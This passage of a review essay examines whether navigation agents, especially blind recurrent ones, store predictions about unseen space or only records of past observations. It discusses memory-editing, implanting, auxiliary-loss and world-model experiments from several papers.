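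We can't tell from this experiment whether the agent uses anticipatory content, because setting every number to zero removes the record of where the robot has been, its current plan and any guesses about the next room all at once. Janny and colleagues observe that the robot could no longer remember which areas it had explored and got stuck. An agent with a perfect literal record and no guesses would have the same problem if it lost that record.

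The robot still reached three quarters of its goals when its memory covered only 3 seconds, in which it makes about nine decisions and travels at most 2 m. The blind agent almost never succeeded without a memory. A camera seems to make memory much less important, at least on these routes.

### Editing a plan

Changing only one item in the memory is a much more precise test than erasing everything. Bush and colleagues did this with the Sokoban agent that they steered from a short route to a long one.

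Because that agent's memory has the same layout as the board, the researchers could edit it square by square. Using the weights of a simple decoder, they marked the short route as one to avoid and only the first square of the long route as one to take. In the examples they show, the decoder detected a new plan along the whole long route a few steps later. The agent's network had apparently filled in the remaining squares itself, which suggests that it used the edited numbers as part of a plan.

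Two other results support the same conclusion. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait. They also examined versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. Extra waiting time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the stage when they could first decode its plans well.

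This is strong evidence that an agent can store predictions of its own moves and act on them. But the Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it can plan without guessing about anything hidden.

Editing an agent's internal state doesn't always change its behavior, even when a decoder can read the information there. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the internal numbers of their maze-solving language model in one layer at a time, its next move didn't change in any of 456 runs. The move also stayed the same in 144 control runs, as it should have, but edits that had no effect at all would produce the same result.

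The researchers suggest that the model spreads the information over many layers. The Sokoban agent also depends more on its stored numbers than the language model does. It carries its plan from step to step in the numbers that the researchers edited, while the language model can look up the maze in its prompt again at every layer.

### Implanting a route in a partly hidden maze

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) comes closer to the case of the blind agent. Li and Liu trained an agent with a GRU memory to navigate mazes of 10 by 10 cells while seeing only the 3 by 3 cells around it. Each time the agent reached the goal, they returned it to the start without erasing its memory, so it could do better on the next attempt. In mazes it had never seen, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time.

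The agent typically needed about 250 steps in a new maze to settle on a good route. When Li and Liu started it with a memory from a run in which it had already found the best route, it settled in about 50 steps.

To find out which part of the memory was responsible, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for a weighted sum of the memory's numbers $h$ and a weighted sum of the pixels $y$ in a picture of the route that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

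$$\rho = \max_{u,\,v}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(u^\top h,\; v^\top y\big)$$

It then repeats the search for further pairs that are unrelated to the earlier ones. The researchers typically selected the 5 to 10 best-matching combinations, out of a memory of 128 numbers, and ran the test again:

| Starting memory | Typical time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Normal | about 250 steps |
| Complete memory of the best route | about 50 steps |
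| Only the selected combinations, with the rest random | about 50 steps |
| Everything except the selected combinations, which are random | about 250 steps |

A small part of the memory thus accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and the agent clearly acts on that part. The design also avoids a weakness of the experiment with the second blind agent, because the same network wrote and read the memory. No second network could have learned to add its own guesses.

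*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what such memories contain. Once an agent has settled on a route, its memory goes through the same cycle of states on every lap. For one type of agent, the distances between the cycles for different routes correlated at 0.95 with the differences between the routes.

They also checked whether this kind of match arises merely because the memory has to produce the right actions. They generated 10,000 sequences of random memory states, adjusted so that each state led to the correct next move. These sequences matched the shape of the routes in only about three independent ways, while a trained agent's memory matched it in more than ten. A trained agent's memory therefore contains more information about its route than just the next move.

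However, when the agent keeps repeating the same route, a record of the last lap also predicts the next one. We can't tell from the experiments whether the memory contains a record or a forecast, and the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. The implanted memory also came from a run in which the agent had already walked the route, so it could help without containing any guesses about unseen cells.

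The mazes also gave the agent very little to base such guesses on. Li and Liu placed obstacles at random, with a probability of about 30% for each cell, and rejected only layouts in which some open cells were cut off from the others. What the agent sees in one cell therefore hardly changes the odds for the next, whereas in a house, one wall makes another wall opposite it more likely. Even an ideal memory would mark almost every unseen cell as about 70% likely to be free, whatever the maze, so an edit would have no maze-specific guess to change.

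## Which kinds of training put predictions into memory?

Training by reward strengthens whatever increases a network's reward, so it will probably put predictions about unseen floor into memory only if storing them leads to better actions. For an agent with a camera, these predictions often make little difference. Suppose a table stands just around a corner. An agent that predicted an obstacle there could steer clear of it early. An agent without this prediction would see the table after turning the corner and walk around it, which might take two extra steps. With the reward that Wijmans and colleagues used, two extra steps reduce the total reward by 0.002 and slightly delay later rewards, whereas reaching the goal adds 2.5.

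The same reasoning applies to obstacles the agent has already seen, because it can usually look at them again. Wijmans and colleagues suggested this about their depth-camera agent.

### Reacting or remembering

*Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains in more detail why training could favour this easy solution. In the paper's example, an agent with a camera enters a room, walks in a loop and sees a square obstacle in the middle. The agent is learning by imitation, so when it is later about to walk into the obstacle, the training algorithm compares its action with that of an ideal navigator, which would turn away.

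The network could learn to turn away by reacting to the obstacle in the current image. It could also build an internal map during the loop and use it to avoid the obstacle. Both methods produce the same action, so the training signal is the same for both.

Bono and colleagues give two reasons the network will tend to learn the reaction. Memory is limited, and a network that only reacts can discard what it sees after one step. The training algorithm also has to trace each error back through the steps that led to it, and the signal usually shrinks along the way. If it shrank by 5% per step, only 0.6% would remain after 100 steps. The network can therefore learn to link an action to the current image much more easily than to an image from 100 steps earlier.

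The argument is about remembering what the agent has seen, but it seems even stronger for predicting what it hasn't seen, because prediction also requires the network to learn how buildings are usually laid out. The argument is weaker when the agent would look too late for the information to help. For example, an agent at a fork between two corridors could avoid a detour by guessing which one is a dead end. Even then, the network could make the guess at the fork, from the current image and its weights, without having stored it beforehand.

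### A blind helper

To make reacting impossible, Bono and colleagues added a second network that has no camera. Every 3 m along the main agent's route, this helper receives the main agent's memory and has to reach 20 nearby subgoals, one at a time, each 3 to 5 m away in a straight line. It can avoid obstacles only if the memory contains information about them. The simulator calculates the shortest path to each subgoal, and training minimises

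$$\sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{B} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\bar{a}_{k,j},\, \bar{a}^*_{k,j}\big)$$

where $j$ counts the subgoals, $k$ counts the helper's steps, $\bar{a}$ is the helper's prediction and $\bar{a}^*$ is the correct action. The penalty $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large when the helper gave the correct action a low probability.

Training adjusts both the helper and the network that writes the main agent's memory, so the helper's mistakes change what the main agent stores. In the experiment with two blind agents, by contrast, no training signal passed from the second agent back to the first.

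The choice of subgoals affects what the main agent learns to store. Bono and colleagues dropped subgoals that the helper could reach by walking almost straight towards them. They also wanted to avoid subgoals outside the area the main agent had observed, because the helper would then have to rely on "regularities in environment layouts" instead of the memory. Subgoals outside that area would train the main agent to anticipate, so the method mainly trains it to retain what it has seen.

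Some unobserved subgoals may have remained, since the stated selection rules limit distance but not visibility. But even a training set full of such subgoals wouldn't necessarily put the guesses into memory, because the helper trains in the same buildings and could learn the buildings' regularities itself.

### Did the helper improve navigation?

Each agent trained for 50 million steps with one of several methods and then for another 50 million by reward alone. Bono and colleagues tested the agents in new buildings, with and without artificial noise in the images and movements:

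| First stage of training | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Imitation on the main routes and the short trips to subgoals | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Imitation and drawing a map of the observed area | 94.9% | 76.7% |
| Imitation and a helper that receives the memory at every step | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitation and a helper that starts with a copy of the memory | 95.5% | 80.7% |

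The paper's main comparison lists scores for the helper method from two different versions, shown in the last two rows: 95.5% without noise and 90.9% with noise. Neither version clearly beats imitation on the same trips. The helper's advantage is clearer when images are scarce. An agent trained with the helper alone reached 92.9% without noise with only 2.5 million camera images in the first stage, compared with 50 million for the agents in the first two rows.

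In 11 trips with a real robot in a large office, the agent trained with the helper and imitation completed 9, compared with 8 for imitation alone, 5 for reward alone and 4 for a conventional system that builds a map and plans on it. Its routes were also more direct than those of the imitation agent, with an SPL of 45.6 against 36.3. These results are encouraging, but the one-trip difference between those two agents could easily be chance.

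### Maps decoded from the helped agent

Bono and colleagues trained decoders to draw a map of 95 by 95 cells from each agent's memory. The correct map contained only what the agent had observed, so the test measures retention. Besides IoU, they used two new scores. They picked ten reachable points on each true map and checked how many were also reachable on the decoded one. For each of these, they compared the lengths of the shortest paths on the two maps:

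$$\min\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell^*},\, \frac{\ell^*}{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length on the decoded map and $\ell^*$ the length on the true one. A point that is unreachable on the decoded map scores 0. The last column gives the average, multiplied by 100:

| Training | IoU | Points reachable on the decoded map | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 31.0% | 37.9% | 10.1 |
| Imitation, with memory reset between trips | 25.5% | 45.2% | 11.0 |
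| Imitation, with memory carried over between trips | 11.9% | 13.2% | 3.5 |
| Helper and imitation | 19.8% | 66.5% | 14.7 |

The helper made the maps worse on IoU but better on the two new scores. Bono and colleagues conclude that the memory preserves what is useful for navigation rather than the exact shape of the floor.

However, the new scores are easy to raise by marking too many cells as free. If a decoder marked every cell as free, all the points would be reachable, and the path score would exceed 50 as long as the true paths were less than twice as long as the straight line. Such a map would score higher than all four agents without containing any information. In the conference version of *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) call this part speculative and say that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from it.

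Agents trained as in the third row reached 94.2% of their goals without noise, yet their maps were by far the worst. Like the camera network of Subedi and colleagues, they navigated well without easily decoded geometry.

### Hiding the view from the agent itself

An older experiment shows that prediction can emerge from reward alone if the agent has to act without seeing. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, gave an agent the real observation $o$ at each step only with probability $p$. The rest of the time, a second network $M$ supplied a substitute, which it calculated from the agent's previous input and action:

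$$\tilde{o}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(\tilde{o}_t, a_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Freeman and colleagues call this observational dropout. They trained both networks only to increase the agent's reward and never scored $M$ on the accuracy of its substitute observations.

In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and balance it. It still succeeded when it saw only a tenth of the real observations, and about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To find out whether $M$ had become a usable model of the cart and pole, the researchers trained new agents entirely on its output and then gave them the real task. Some swung the pole up and balanced it briefly. This worked best when $p$ had been about 3 to 5%. At high values of $p$, the agent could do the task without a model and $M$ never became one, which fits the easy-solution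 argument very well.

The other two tasks show what kind of prediction emerged. In a grid world, the agent collected randomly placed apples and avoided fires, seeing only the squares around it. When the agent moved one square to the right, everything in view should have shifted left and a new column should have appeared. The version of $M$ that Freeman and colleagues examined had learned this shift for only two of the four directions, which was enough to do well. Even then, it predicted the squares already in view much better than the new ones. It had learned to update a record of what the agent had seen, but the apples' random placement left little to predict about the new squares.

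In a driving game, where the track is more regular, the agent still coped when the researchers hid 70% of the images. In examples from another agent that saw only 10% of them, $M$ predicted upcoming curves. In one case it predicted a turn that wasn't there, then corrected the prediction when it received the next real image. These predictions resemble guesses about unseen ground, though part of a curve may have been visible in the last real image.

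The design helped produce readable predictions, because $M$'s output had to take the place of an observation. But in the grid world, a more flexible version of $M$ learned outputs that the researchers couldn't interpret, although the agents using it did almost as well. The blind agent's memory doesn't have to resemble an observation, so reward could make it useful without making it contain predictions.

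### Predicting several steps ahead

In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, also from 2019, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues trained the memory directly to support prediction. They argue that predicting only the next image is a poor way to do this. It is enough in theory, because a network that could always predict the next image perfectly could predict the whole future one image at a time. In practice, the next image looks much like the current one, so the network has another easy solution, which is to predict it from the last few images and ignore everything older. Predicting the view after a half-turn is harder, because it requires information about what is behind the agent.

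Their system has a recurrent memory $b_t$. A second recurrent network starts from $b_t$ and runs forward for $k$ steps, receiving the agent's actions but no images. An image generator then has to predict what the camera shows at that point. The loss adds up the penalty

$$-\log p\big(x_{t+k} \mid b_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}\big)$$

over different starting times $t$ and distances $k$, where $x_{t+k}$ is the real image.

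Gregor and colleagues tested how prediction affects memory in a simulated city of randomly placed coloured boxes. A hand-written program steered the agent, so reward played no part. A separate decoder then drew a map of the city from the agent's frozen memory. Predicting further ahead improved the maps, up to a point. In the examples they show, the mean squared error was about 160 for a system that predicted one step ahead and about 117 for one that predicted up to 12 steps ahead. The systems also had different losses and memory designs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the longer horizon.

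The type of loss also mattered. The system with the larger error used a contrastive loss, which trains a network to pick the correct future from several alternatives instead of generating an image of it. This loss gave the most accurate information about the agent's position but poor maps. The researchers suggest that a network can distinguish moments by tracking the agent's position closely, without learning the layout.

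A building appeared on the decoded maps when the agent saw it and stayed there after the agent could no longer see it. This is good evidence that the agent remembered buildings, but not that it anticipated ones it hadn't seen, because they were placed at random and couldn't be predicted.

In a house, the same loss would also encourage guesses about unseen rooms, since some of the future images would show them. But the loss depends only on the final image, so the second network or the image generator could make those guesses even if $b_t$ held only a record of what the agent had seen. Training a system to predict therefore doesn't guarantee that its memory contains the predictions.

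### A loss for the agent's current position

An extra loss can change what researchers can decode about the future even if it doesn't concern the future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode their foraging agents' past and future positions only with an extra loss for the current position $p_t$:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the position that a small output layer predicts from the memory. The loss had a weight of only 0.025 in training, and leaving it out had little effect on the agents' movement patterns.

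An agent trained on reward alone would have only a weak and delayed signal for learning to store its position, which requires adding up its movements over hundreds of steps. For the same reason, its memory might lack guesses about unseen places even where they would help.

### Recent navigators trained to predict

Models that predict the results of actions have since become a central part of robot learning, according to Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*. Three examples show how differently a navigator can use prediction:

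| System | What it predicts | Navigation without the prediction loss | Evidence about the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigation World Models* | Future camera images | No such test is possible, because the predictor is a separate network | The predictor receives only the last four images |
| *FutureNav* | A numerical summary of the next view | Success falls by up to 5 points | No decoding results |
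| *GLAM* | Future map contents and a route | No result yet | The map is explicit and contains only real observations |

*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with a billion parameters to generate the images a camera would record along a proposed route. To choose a route, the system generates images for several candidates and picks the one whose last image looks most like the goal. It can also rank routes proposed by an existing navigator. In unfamiliar places, it can generate a whole trip from a single image, so it does predict unseen space. But it makes these predictions on request, from its weights and a few recent images, and doesn't accumulate them in a memory of the trip.

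A prediction can also be plausible without being useful. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, call a model "actionable" only if its predictions measurably improve what the agent does or learns. Of the three systems, *FutureNav* has the clearest evidence of such an improvement.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FutureNav*, fine-tuned a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to follow written directions. During training, one extra output layer predicted a summary of the next view from the current state and the chosen action. Another predicted it without the action, and a third had to identify which action had led from the previous view to the current one. The summary came from a frozen network that extracts spatial information from images. These are the results in unfamiliar buildings:

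| Losses used in training | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 50.1% | 45.1 |
| Plus identifying the previous action | 50.8% | 45.8 |
| Plus predicting the next view without the action | 51.6% | 46.9 |
| Plus predicting the next view from the action | 53.0% | 48.3 |
| All of these | 55.1% | 50.1 |

The system normally doesn't use the extra layers after training, so the gain must come from changes they caused in the rest of the network. Prediction evidently helped, but the network could learn to predict the next view well without guessing what is in the next room, because that view is only one action away and most of it is usually visible already. The gain was much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7 points of success, when Zhang and colleagues used other kinds of image summaries as the target. Learning more about the geometry of visible space could therefore explain much of the improvement.

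*GLAM* (Ieong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to predicting an unseen floor plan. The paper describes a robot that searches for objects while building a three-dimensional map of visual features. A network uses the map so far, the goal and the robot's position to predict what the map will contain later in the trip and where the robot should go. The robot found 86.9% of its targets, compared with 78.5% for another map-based system on the same episodes, but its SPL was only slightly higher, at 48.4 compared with 47.7. Ieong and colleagues say these results don't isolate the contribution of map prediction, and they haven't yet published a comparison without it.

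The system in *GLAM* adds only real observations to its map and keeps its predictions separate. Its memory is therefore a record by design, and a network reads that record to make the predictions. *GLAM* shows that a capable navigator can work this way, and the same arrangement could also explain the blind agents' maps and shortcuts.

The network outputs a single prediction and learns by minimising squared error, which limits how well it can predict unseen rooms. If a doorway leads to a corridor in half of the training houses and to a large room in the other half, the best single prediction is an average of the two, which matches neither.

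### Agents that nobody trained to predict

The systems trained on prediction show that networks can learn to hold or generate information about places out of view. They aren't evidence that the blind agent learned to do so, because it was trained without a prediction loss. If anything, the gains from extra losses suggest that networks often fail to learn useful information from reward or imitation alone.

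Some of those gains may only reflect faster learning. When trained with all its losses, *FutureNav* matched the final success rate of the version without them after about 63% of the training schedule. Wijmans and colleagues trained their blind agent for about 2 billion steps, compared with the 100 million that Bono and colleagues used, so it had more time to learn such content slowly.

The easy-solution argument is also weaker for a blind agent, which can't see walls and so has to remember them. But the agent can still handle unseen floor easily by storing only a record and guessing when it has to choose a route. If this leads to the same actions as storing predictions would, the agent earns the same reward.

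Prediction training could still help test the original claim by providing an agent known to store guesses. Researchers could train a blind agent with an extra loss that requires a simple decoder to predict unvisited cells better from the agent's memory than from an exact record of the trip. They could then apply the other tests to the trained agent, such as comparing how far second agents stray from the old path. A test that failed to detect stored guesses in this agent could not rule them out in the original one.
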